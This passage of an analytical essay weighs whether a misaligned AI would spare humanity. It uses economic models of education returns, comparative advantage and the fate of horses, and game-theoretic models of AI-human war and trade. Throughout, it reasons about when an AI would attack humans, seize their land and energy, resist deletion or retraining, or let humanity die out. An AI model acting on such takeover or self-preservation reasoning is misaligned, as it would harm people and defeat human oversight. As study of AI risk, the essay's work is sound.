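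The comparison with bees shows that a huge gap in intelligence does not by itself make the less intelligent party useless. It offers less reassurance about what would happen if a substitute became available. Bees raise their own young, feed on the flowers they pollinate and use very little land that farmers want, so a mechanical pollinator would have to be very cheap to compete. People need much more, including farmland, housing and power stations. Livestock may be a closer comparison, and *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, suggests that people would keep far fewer cows if they had another way to get milk and meat.

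Beekeepers give bees hives and treat their diseases because healthy bees pollinate more. They do not try to make bees more intelligent, and nobody has found that doing so would be worth the expense. The comparison with bees therefore supports maintaining people as they are, and the argument for investing in people needs a further reason to think that improving them would be worthwhile.

### Schooling against computers

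Education is one improvement whose returns economists have measured many times. In *Returns to investment in education*, a World Bank review, Psacharopoulos and Patrinos examined 1,120 estimates from 139 countries and found an average return of about 9 per cent for each extra year of schooling. Roughly, this means that someone who gives up $30,000 in wages to study for a year will earn about $2,700 more in every later year.

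Economists disagree about how much of this the schooling causes, since people who stay in school longer might have earned more anyway. *Causal returns to education* (Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, 2026), a newer survey, uses studies that try to isolate the effect, for example by looking at policy changes, and finds a return of about 10 per cent. *The returns to education* (Clark and Nielsen, 2026) found an average of 8.2 per cent in 79 such estimates, but also signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. Correcting for the missing studies lowered the estimate to between zero and 3 per cent. *The Returns to Education: A Comment* reanalyses the same data with several standard corrections, all of which give about 5 or 6 per cent. For a typical person, 5 to 10 per cent seems a fair guess.

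An AI that controlled the whole economy might get more than this, because a graduate's wages leave out what everyone else gains from the graduate's ideas. Jones cites an estimate that research spending earns society about 50 per cent a year. But the AI would also earn that return on research by machines, since R in the idea equation counts human and machine researchers alike. If the AI ran a billion machine researchers, the world's 10 million human researchers would be about 1 per cent of the total. Their contribution might still cover humanity's upkeep in a large enough economy, but the AI would have to consider how many more machine researchers it could run on the same resources, especially as it would be feeding about a thousand people for every human researcher.

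An AI can also copy a trained system, with everything it has learned, in the time it takes to transfer the files, as long as it has a spare computer to run it on, whereas every human child has to learn to read from the beginning. Building the extra computers takes longer, but if their capacity doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades, it would grow about a thousandfold in the 20 years it takes to raise a worker. Jones explains that schooling raises a researcher's productivity by a fixed amount, perhaps doubling it after 20 years of study, and the next generation has to repeat the process to reach the same level. Americans born in the 1970s spent almost twice as long in education as those born in the 1880s, but the figure has since stopped rising.

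The 20-year wait matters most when the AI has good alternative investments. If these return r a year, one unit of output due in 20 years is worth 1/(1 + r)^20 today, which is 0.55 units at a return of 3 per cent but only 0.005 at 30 per cent.

Raising a child costs something every year, so suppose it costs one unit a year for 20 years and the child then works for 40 years. The last column of the table shows how much the grown worker would have to produce each year, beyond their own upkeep, for the AI to break even.

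| Return on alternatives | Value today of 1 unit due in 20 years | Yearly surplus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 189 |

If an AI required a 3 per cent annual return, ordinary workers might well produce enough to repay the cost of raising them. At 30 per cent, each adult would have to produce 189 times the annual cost of raising a child, every year, after paying for their own food and housing. Some inventors have produced at least that much, but an AI would have to raise a great many children to find them.

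A return of 30 per cent a year may be realistic if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. In the fastest AI scenario in a recent paper by Jones, economic growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by the same year in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on Jones's paper. An economy's growth rate is not the same as the return on an investment, but an AI whose machines could expand by 30 per cent a year would have little reason to accept a much lower return elsewhere. Even at 13 per cent, a unit due in 20 years is worth only 0.09 today.

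Investing in adults who are already alive looks much more worthwhile, because their parents and teachers have already raised and trained them. An AI that took over tomorrow would inherit billions of trained workers at no cost beyond their upkeep. It might cure an engineer's illness or teach a nurse to use a new machine, since both could recover their cost within months. It would have much less reason to pay to raise the engineer's children. An AI that followed this reasoning strictly could treat the present generation well and still let humanity die out.

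### What could rescue the argument

The argument would be much stronger if people could contribute something that machines could not copy at any reasonable price. In Jones's model, even a small contribution of this kind might matter. When machines do a share α of research tasks, the rate at which ideas are produced is proportional to R^(1−α), where R is the number of human researchers. Doubling R produces ideas about 41 per cent faster if α is 0.5, but only 7 per cent faster if α is 0.9. But as long as α is below 1, there are no new ideas without human researchers, so an AI in that position would be reckless to kill the only minds that could do the remaining tasks.

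This protection might not extend to the next generation. In the same model, growth can explode before machines have taken over all of research. If β were 2/3, growth would explode once machines did two-thirds of the research tasks. People would still be essential, but the AI's other investments would be growing so fast that it would have little reason to wait 20 years for a child to grow up. It would do better to look after the researchers it had and put the rest of its effort into automating their work.

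Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such remaining tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest part. Computers can do enormous calculations in an instant, but people still have to decide what to calculate or which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's article by the managing editor of the journal that published it, repeats his remark that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, replacing all cognitive labour with AI would raise total output by only 19 per cent.

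Any weak link that slowed the growth of the machine economy would lower the return on the AI's other investments, making a child a better investment by comparison. But it would make people themselves valuable only if the weak link were human, and several of the limits that Conversable Economist mentions are not, such as land, natural resources and energy production. A shortage of land would make matters worse for humanity, because people need land to live on.

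AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it hard to believe that original ideas need a human mind. AI systems settled several open problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they also did research-level calculations in physics. But human mathematicians had posed the problems, and a computer can check a proof, so an AI can find out whether it is right without a real-world test. If Reed is correct, progress will be slower in fields where ideas can only be tested in the real world. The wider economy has changed less than mathematics has. The economics blog Noahpinion describes recent productivity growth as fairly robust but nothing amazing, and notes that many people find this surprising given what AI can do.

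Taking much comfort from this would be risky. People may still be better than machines at choosing worthwhile questions, but which questions are worthwhile depends on the goal. If a misaligned AI's goal were to make paperclips, it would need answers that helped it make more of them, and people never trained their taste for that. Learning from the world also takes experiments and time, but machines could provide both once they had laboratories and robots.

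New ideas might also stop being valuable. Jones considers the possibility that technology has a maximum level, which machines would reach in a finite time. After that, output could grow only by adding more machines, and another mind would have nothing left to invent.

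## The case that trade would pay both sides better than conflict

Taxing people or investing in them makes most sense for an AI that already has the upper hand. Before then, an AI might be strong enough to fight humanity but unsure of winning. A war would use up resources, wreck some of what the AI hoped to seize and perhaps destroy the AI itself. Some writers argue that both such an AI and humanity would gain more from trade than from war.

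The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop this argument in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They propose that AI systems, like companies, should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The purpose is to make peace worth more to a misaligned AI than war, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems deserve these rights.

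### Why both sides might attack

Under present law, AI systems are property, and their owners can delete or retrain them at will. A company whose AI shared 40 per cent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80 per cent. The AI could foresee this and would have reason to resist. The police and the army would probably side with the company. Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing left to lose. So Thompson's sanctions game, where fear of a penalty makes the AI buy its zinc, works only if the AI expects to keep something by obeying.

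Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AI as a two-player game. Each player can either attack the other, by trying to disempower it permanently, or leave it alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The numbers are only illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a winner can use the loser's resources, that war destroys some of those resources, that attacking is better than defending, and that war is most destructive when both sides attack.

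If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each in peace.

A law against deleting AI systems may not be enough. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, and the law gives an obedient but exploited AI 1,500 of that and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI would do better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans would do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AI would also have good reason to doubt that humans would keep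 the law, because they would lose whatever it gained.

### Many small trades

A contract can make both sides better off. If a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, a price of 3 leaves each with a payoff of 3. Without courts, the buyer might take the goods and refuse to pay, getting 5 and leaving the seller nothing. Each side expects to be cheated, so neither trades. A court that makes cheats pay reduces the payoff from cheating to 2, so both prefer to keep their word.

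A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because the loser of a war would have no court to sue in. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs one vaccine in return for some computing time, and the two sides could keep making such contracts. If each contract is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then prefer to keep trading.

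There is also evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging about trade in general, but neither side in these cases could replace the other with machines, as an advanced AI might be able to do with humans.

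### How patient both sides would have to be

The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this in a footnote and say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only for a very patient player. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a δ of 0.9995, the series is worth 6,000, and it takes 3,583 trades to pass 5,000. At a δ of 0.999, it is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough.

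How hard it is to meet the 0.9994 requirement depends on how often the two sides trade. The table shows the highest yearly return an AI could earn on other investments and still prefer trading to attacking.

| Time between trades | Highest yearly return |
|---|---|
| A year | 0.06% |
| A month | 0.7% |
| A week | 3.2% |
| A day | 24% |

An AI whose machines could expand by 30 per cent a year would value daily trades worth 3 each at about 4,200 in total, which is less than it would gain by attacking, so it would attack. But humanity might make billions of contracts with AI systems, and a day of trade could bring far more than 3. As a rough rule, trade is the better choice if a year's gains from it, as a percentage of the gains from an attack, exceed the yearly return the AI could get elsewhere.

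The paper's appendix works through a game of three rounds, also without discounting. Each round of honest trade is worth 4 to each side and a one-sided attack is worth 10, so three rounds of trade are worth more than an attack, 12 to 10. With discounting, this holds only if the discount factor δ is above about 0.82. The example also assumes, less obviously, that an attack replaces everything the attacker has earned so far. An AI that has traded honestly for two rounds has 8. If it could keep that, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18, while trading would bring it to 12. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. But even in such a game, an AI that keeps its earnings has reason to compare an attack only with the trades still to come, and it can make that comparison again every day.

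The model also leaves out the replacement option. In the model, an AI that wins gets 5,000 and the game ends, but a real one would go on to use the land and power stations it had seized. If its machines then produced 2 units per round, trading would bring only 1 unit more per round than winning, and trade would be the better choice only if δ were above 0.9998. If they produced 3, trade would not be the better choice at any δ.

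### Trust

Even where trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium: neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. An AI that is sure humans will attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Peace therefore lasts only if each side expects the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

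The more the trades are worth, the less the AI has to trust humans not to attack. Suppose the trades are worth 6,000 to the AI and the chance that humans attack is p. Trading is then worth 6,000(1 − p) and attacking is worth 5,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, so trading is better if p is below one half. If the trades were worth only 5,100, p would have to be below about 9 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, before any AI is able to attack. People would then give up some of the work that weak AI systems could have done for free, which would be a more convincing signal than a promise. The signal would be weaker if people could easily cancel the rights later, and Salib and Goldstein expect that people would override the rights after a serious attack by an AI.

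### How powerful the AI could become

Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AI systems of "moderate power", which have a real chance of escaping human control but would risk losing a war against humans. People can reliably control weaker systems, whether or not those systems have rights. Much stronger systems could defeat humanity with little loss to themselves, and might not need anything from it.

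They think the moderate range could be very wide, partly because human work might remain valuable even after machines became better at all of it. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers, but if controlling robots used up computing power, it might find more primes by paying people to do the maintenance. It could pay them with a vaccine formula it could easily produce.

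Whether trade would pay an AI better than conflict depends on what the AI is short of. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could save them by hiring people. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein say an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and leave humans to "starve in the dark". They suggest that a more powerful AI might build fusion reactors and no longer be short of energy. That seems possible, but such an AI could presumably build chip factories too. Even if it did hire people, their wages might not cover the cost of living.

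People could also sell the AI the things they own, but that trade would end once the AI had bought what it wanted. After that, only people's continuing work or a continuing threat from them would give the AI a reason to keep the peace. The threat could work even if people could not win a conflict. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over, since this would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people.

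### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that even AI systems far more capable than people would have little reason to rob them. The systems could sell their work, become enormously rich and buy what they wanted. Planning a takeover is risky, because every additional ally might expose the plot. Barnett thinks human weakness makes people easy to defeat but also reduces the gain from defeating them, just as a billionaire gains very little by robbing somebody on the minimum wage. Humans might live on their investments even if their work became worthless.

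Barnett also argues that AI systems would want secure property rights for their own protection. If there were many AI systems, they would need rules against robbing each other, and seizing human property would weaken those rules. Newer models would also eventually make each AI obsolete, so it might not want robbing the obsolete to be accepted. Barnett compares humans to people over 80, whom younger people could easily rob. Societies protect older people's savings, partly because taking them would make everyone else worry about losing their own.

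The comparison with elderly people is less reassuring than it looks, because younger people expect to be 80 one day and many of them love someone who already is. No AI expects to become human, so a rule that protected AI property but not human property might suit every AI. AI systems that could defeat humanity together could also agree to divide human property among themselves. Barnett doubts that all AI systems would unite against humans, and much of the argument depends on this doubt.

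Wages are another problem. If a company can train a new AI to do the same work for less, an AI selling its labour may not get rich. It might then see more to gain from theft than Barnett expects.

### Would people threaten an AI they depend on?

The economist Joshua Gans questions a different motive for killing people, the fear that they might switch the AI off. In a blog post, he observes that people are not slowing down AI development, despite warnings that it might kill them, because AI is worth too much to them. He argues that they would be just as reluctant to threaten a superintelligence that made them rich, so it would not need to kill them in self-defence unless it stopped being economically valuable to them.

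Gans's argument reverses the usual question by asking what the AI is worth to humans. But people can depend on AI in general and still be willing to switch off any particular system. OpenAI has retired older models such as GPT-4o, and Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do the same with misaligned AI systems whenever a better one is available. Gans's argument also doesn't remove an AI's motive to take people's resources.

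An earlier model, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), reaches an optimistic conclusion by another route. It starts with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI begins with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. It keeps doing so as long as a little more strength brings in more resources than it uses. If that remains true at every level of strength, the AI becomes stronger than every human and takes everything.

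Gans then adds two assumptions. The AI can improve itself only by creating other AI systems with specialised goals, and it can gain power only by creating one that specialises in power. The paperclip AI faces the same problem that humans faced when they built it. An AI built to gather power would be stronger than its maker and would take the maker's resources too. The paperclip AI therefore never switches one on. It creates only research assistants, stays weak and gets all its resources through voluntary trade.

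The result depends heavily on the paperclip AI being certain to lose control of a power-seeking AI. Suppose it could make 100 paperclips by staying weak and 10,000 with the help of an obedient power-seeking AI, but none if that AI turned on it. It should take the gamble unless the chance of that happening is above 99 per cent. People are building powerful AI despite a risk of losing control, as Gans points out in a blog post, and it isn't clear why a paperclip maximiser would be more cautious. Gans also acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goals.

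### When the balance of power shifts

The main objection to all these bargains, drawn from research on why countries go to war, is that they may not last. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war is puzzling if governments are rational. Suppose two sides each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. Fearon explained war between rational parties mainly by disagreement about who would win and by commitment problems, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a deal that would suit them both.

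Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this to AI and finds a significant chance of war, a much gloomier conclusion than that of the paper with Salib. AI systems' abilities are hard to measure, and there has been no war between humans and machines to help either side guess who would win. The worst commitment problem is that AI keeps improving.

Suppose, for example, that the world yields 100 units a year for ten years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. The AI has an even chance of winning a war this year and a 95 per cent chance in any later year. If humans fight now, they can expect half of 80 units a year, or 400 in total. If they wait, fighting would give them an expected 5 per cent of 80 units, or 4 a year, so from next year the AI never has to give them more than that. Even if the AI let them have everything this year, they would get only 100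 + 9 × 4 = 136 units in total, so they do better to attack now.

Yet an even split for all ten years would give each side 500, more than either would get from war. The AI would be willing to promise this, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was strong. It also knows that humans have a reason to attack, so it may attack first. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed that the lack of enforceable promises can cause war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

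A slow shift in power is less dangerous than a sudden one, because the two sides can adjust their bargain gradually. Goldstein worries that AI progress could be fast and uneven, as systems suddenly gain new abilities or start to improve themselves. Some of the most important bargains would also shift power. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch, and humans would lose relative power by letting it improve itself. Goldstein likens this to the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage, so neither side can safely give it up.

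Salib and Goldstein answer that trade makes both sides richer, so a rising AI has less reason to overturn the arrangement. They would also forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and punish breaches by taking away money or the right to trade. But Goldstein considers this kind of bargain about power unusually hard to reach. He and Salib also accept that a moderately powerful AI might use its rights to become strong enough to win easily, in which case the rights would have postponed the war until humans had no chance.

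Even if the peace held, the terms would get worse for humans. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 per cent of the world's resources, it could expect to get about 98 per cent of them by fighting, so humans could bargain for at most 2 per cent. That share might be plenty in a vastly richer economy, but today people use about a third of the world's land for farming alone. A reader of Goldstein's forum post introducing the war paper remarked that ants that could bargain with people would still have to solve most of the problem of survival.

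### Settlers and Native Americans

The history of North America offers a rough test of whether trade survives a shift in power. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) argue that white settlers and Native Americans sometimes negotiated over land and sometimes fought for it because people choose whichever option leaves them better off. According to an article on their work in The American Conservative, better weapons on one side make violence more likely, while clear land rights that other tribes recognise make a bargain more likely.

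From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade, according to a newspaper column quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. In the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, dates the end of the peaceful period a little earlier, to about 1830.

The column links the change to the standing army the United States created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards, they could get the land while the army fought for it. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar problem with AI companies. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back.

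The commitment problem would predict this pattern of treaties while fighting was hard and war once it became easier. The pattern doesn't prove that the army caused the change, because the frontier was also moving west into different land and towards different peoples. Counting treaties probably also makes the early decades look more peaceful than they were. For example, a minority of Cherokee leaders signed the Treaty of New Echota in 1835, and the government used it to force the whole nation west, a journey on which thousands died. Treaty terms generally got worse for Native nations as American settlement advanced.

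This history also counts against Barnett's argument about property rights. Settlers cared a great deal about their courts and land titles, but taking Native land did not make their own titles worthless. They could uphold property rights among themselves and deny them to outsiders.

Relations between Europeans and Native Americans also depended on what each side wanted. The economist Jennifer Roback, quoted in an Independent Institute article, notes that the fur trade was profitable for Europeans and gave them a reason to stay on friendly terms. Fur traders needed Native hunters to keep hunting, whereas farmers wanted the land itself and could work it without the people who lived there.

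## The case that humans would not be worth their keep

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be more like the farmers than the fur traders. It would want land, energy and matter, and it could use them without human help. They accept that people are useful for many things, but they argue on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI would keep people only if people were the best way to get something it wanted. They add that healthy, free people are hardly ever the most efficient way to do anything.

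Yudkowsky and Soares also think that optimists tend to reason backwards, starting from a pleasant outcome, such as a thriving human civilisation, and looking for reasons why an AI might want it. They would start from what the AI wants and look for the most efficient way to get it. This is a fair criticism of some arguments for human usefulness, such as the argument that an AI would keep society running as a source of data. It is less fair to Thompson, who does start from what the AI wants but considers too few ways of getting it.

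The critics' case is strongest against the argument from comparative advantage, which Thompson uses, as do Salib and Goldstein, to explain why an AI would still want human work. The critics accept the arithmetic of the Freedonia and Sylvania example, but object that an AI might gain more by taking than by trading, that wages might not cover the cost of living, and that an AI could build itself a better trading partner.

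### Taking instead of trading

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with being left alone. Freedonia and Sylvania both work fewer hours with trade than in isolation, and either could refuse a price that left it worse off. The online essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this assumes both countries own themselves and can walk away. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have had reason to give each country the work in which it had a comparative advantage. But the Portuguese could no longer have refused his terms, and he would have decided how much of the wine they kept.

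*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how much more an AI could gain by taking people's resources than by trading with them. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy that used to make one, and the AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make the video itself. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

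So the trade saves the AI 10 joules, while seizing the energy would bring it 10,000. Seizure also takes resources and carries risks, and an AI that might lose a war could find these too great. But in this example, trade is better only if the AI would use or lose more than 9,990 joules in taking the 10,000.

### Wages below the cost of living

Suppose that the AI never steals and hires anyone worth hiring. Comparative advantage then determines which tasks people should do but not what they earn, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.) Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* is more hopeful about human work but concedes this point. Both sides gain from a trade, but comparative advantage doesn't determine how they divide the gain, and very cheap computing power could push wages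 down far.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Commenters on the blog post *What about the horses* discuss this as a "biologically imposed minimal wage", because anyone who had to live on less would starve. One of them quotes the economist Ben Golub's objection that this is a cost, not a minimum wage. The distinction matters because a government can make employers pay a minimum wage, but no one has to cover the cost of a worker's food just because the worker needs to eat.

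The table gives an invented example of a person who has a comparative advantage but can't earn enough to eat. Each column shows two alternative ways to spend a day.

| A day's work | Person | Machine using 1 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cleaned | 200 | 200 |
| or circuit designs checked | 1 | 100 |

To clean 200 panels, the person gives up checking one design and the machine gives up checking 100, so the person has a very large comparative advantage in cleaning. But if the AI can always run another machine, it can have those panels cleaned for 1 kWh, assuming that figure includes the energy used to build the machine, and it will never pay a person more than that for the same work. The person's body needs 2.4 kWh a day, so even the highest possible wage leaves a shortfall of 1.4 kWh, before any heating, housing or children. Growing the food also takes far more energy than the food contains.

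If the machines became ten times as efficient at both tasks, the person's comparative advantage would stay the same, but the highest possible wage would fall to 0.1 kWh. The theorem implies only that somebody with another source of food could still take the job and be slightly better off. As Yudkowsky puts it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, it isn't always profitable to pay horses enough hay to live on.

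### Building a better partner

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of trading partners, so Freedonia has to deal with Sylvania as it is. The AI researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy have pointed out that an AI might be able to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects a capable enough AI to do this as soon as it can rearrange people's atoms into something more useful, which might be a drone that doesn't need to be paid.

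Yudkowsky makes a similar point about selling a cookie to a billionaire for $77. The billionaire must get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie and must also be unable to buy the same cookie for less.

This objection applies even to people who earn their keep, because the AI might get more from using the same resources another way. On the 2.4 kWh that keeps one person alive, the machines in the example would clean 480 panels a day instead of 200. The blog post *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* likewise predicts that people would use valuable inputs less efficiently than AI systems. It adds that people can adapt only so far to new kinds of work, and that dealing with them takes effort. An AI might spend more effort explaining a job to a person and checking the result than doing the job itself.

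In AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, the researcher Katja Grace disputes the claim that humans would have as little to offer a superintelligence as ants have to offer us. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks or chase other insects off crops, and people would plausibly pay for all of this. Grace thinks we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them, a problem that an AI and humans would not have. This is a good answer to the claim that weakness alone rules out trade. But ants would be worth hiring partly because nobody can build a machine as small, cheap and capable as an ant, whereas a superintelligence might well be able to build a machine that does whatever a person does.

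### What happened to horses

Working horses went through something close to what the critics fear. In a paper on the parallel with AI, the Hoover Institution historian Matthew Lowenstein writes that for nearly 6,000 years human progress mostly increased the demand for horses. Railways, for example, replaced horses on long journeys, but they brought so much more traffic that the need for horses on short journeys grew by more than the railways had replaced. Railway companies even used horses to move their wagons where there was no track. For a long time, people who warned that canals, railways and bicycles would make horses obsolete were wrong.

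The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at more than 25 million in 1920. By then, engines could do almost everything a horse could, and do it better, so a growing economy no longer needed more horses. Replacing them still took decades, because trucks were of little use to a farmer without a decent road, and many farms did not have one until after the Second World War. By 1970 about 3 million animals were left, a fall of almost 90 per cent.

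A horse eats whether or not anyone has work for it, so its owner has to compare the value of the work with the cost of the feed. The economic historian Gregory Clark describes how the number of working horses in Britain fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. Every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed, and certainly not for breeding a replacement. The population could therefore shrink even where owners kept their old horses, because they had no reason to raise foals.

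Engines did the work of horses and also freed the land used to grow horse feed. Many people were fond of horses, but as Lowenstein says, they were not fond enough to set aside huge areas for that purpose for ever.

Most of the remaining horses were still useful, for example in sport, or belonged to people who liked them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* (If Anyone Builds It) that even fewer would have survived if there had been an artificial horse that was cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate. A misaligned AI would not be fond of people. And even if a fifth of humanity survived, as with horses, it would still be the worst thing that has ever happened.

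### Death as a side effect

The objections so far concern an AI that weighs up what people are worth to it. Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would probably kill them by using the things they need, even if it never gave them much thought. He thinks it would use the Earth's resources even though the sun and the asteroids offer far more, which optimists sometimes give as a reason it would not bother with us. An AI does not have to choose between the sun and the Earth's plants and animals, so it will burn the plants and animals for fuel as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. Even if it left every living thing alone, the Earth would freeze once the AI had surrounded the sun with solar collectors, unless it let a tiny share of the sunlight through.

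Soares adds that an AI could have a motive to kill people deliberately, because a species that has just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. Killing people, Soares argues, would be easier than watching them all forever. One commenter doubts that watching them would be hard, estimating that several superintelligent guards for every human would not use much energy compared with people's bodies. If that is right, an AI that was firmly in control could reduce the risk from humans, R in the decision rule, to almost nothing with modest resources. Guarding people would be much less worthwhile for an AI that was still short of computing power.

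The side-effect argument applies only to an AI that always has a use for more resources. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies will tend to build one. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might not stay harmless either, because its easiest option could be to build hard-working machines to serve it.

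The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Soares at length, puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 per cent, and thinks pure indifference is one of the less likely causes. People might die because rival AI systems were at war and even a few days' head start mattered, or because a fairly weak AI could not win without killing them. Some AI systems might also have goals that conflict with human survival for reasons unrelated to gathering resources.

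Christiano mainly objects that sparing humanity would take so few of an established AI's resources that even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would save them. Soares replied that the essay was only about an AI that does not care at all, and that showing real systems would be like that requires a separate argument. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone is likely to build an AI with exactly no concern for people. Thompson's definition of misalignment assumes an AI with no such concern. For an AI that fits the definition, Soares's argument is hard to fault, unless people are useful or dangerous enough to change the AI's calculation.

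### What people have that horses lacked

Unlike horses, people can own property, sign contracts and vote. They start out owning practically everything, including the data centres, and they write the laws. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok says humans are unlikely to share the fate of horses, partly because they control the wealth that AI will create and will spend it on human pursuits.

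Investment income is a good answer to the problem of low wages. A person who earns 1 kWh a day cleaning solar panels needs only another 1.4 kWh from investments to eat. Voters could also tax AI companies and share the money among people without investments. The number of people would then not depend on the value of their work the way the number of horses did. People, unlike horses, also decide for themselves whether to have children.

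Owning property does not answer the objection that an AI could simply take it. The blog post *Give AIs a stake in the future* accepts that AI systems will completely outcompete people, and concludes that humanity's whole stake in the future would depend on the survival of today's laws, contracts and property rights. Wealth might even make things worse for people, because they own the land and power stations that an AI would want, whereas a horse had little worth stealing except its body and its pasture.

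Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ownership on paper would last. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. The mice make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody can say when or how that arrangement would end, but anyone can easily predict that the humans would soon hold the real power.

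They also doubt Barnett's suggestion that robbing humans would make AI systems' own property less safe, since a farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief. AI systems may also be able to establish trust in ways that people cannot. Two of them might inspect each other's code for signs of dishonesty, or jointly build a third system that served both their interests. A human invited to help build that third system could not tell whether it was designed to cheat them.

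Unlike the mice, which had no power to begin with, people will start out controlling the police, the courts and the electricity supply. As long as that gives them a real chance of winning a conflict, contracts and votes help against the objection that an AI could take what it wants instead of trading for it, and Salib and Goldstein's bargains might work. Contracts and votes help much less once an AI has won.

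### While an AI cannot grow

Another reply to the objection that an AI could build a better partner is that it may not be able to do so for some time. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes what AI systems would have to do to sustain themselves and expand without people, including mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips. AI systems that wiped out humanity before they could do all this would presumably soon break down. The article treats self-sufficiency as a fairly late milestone.

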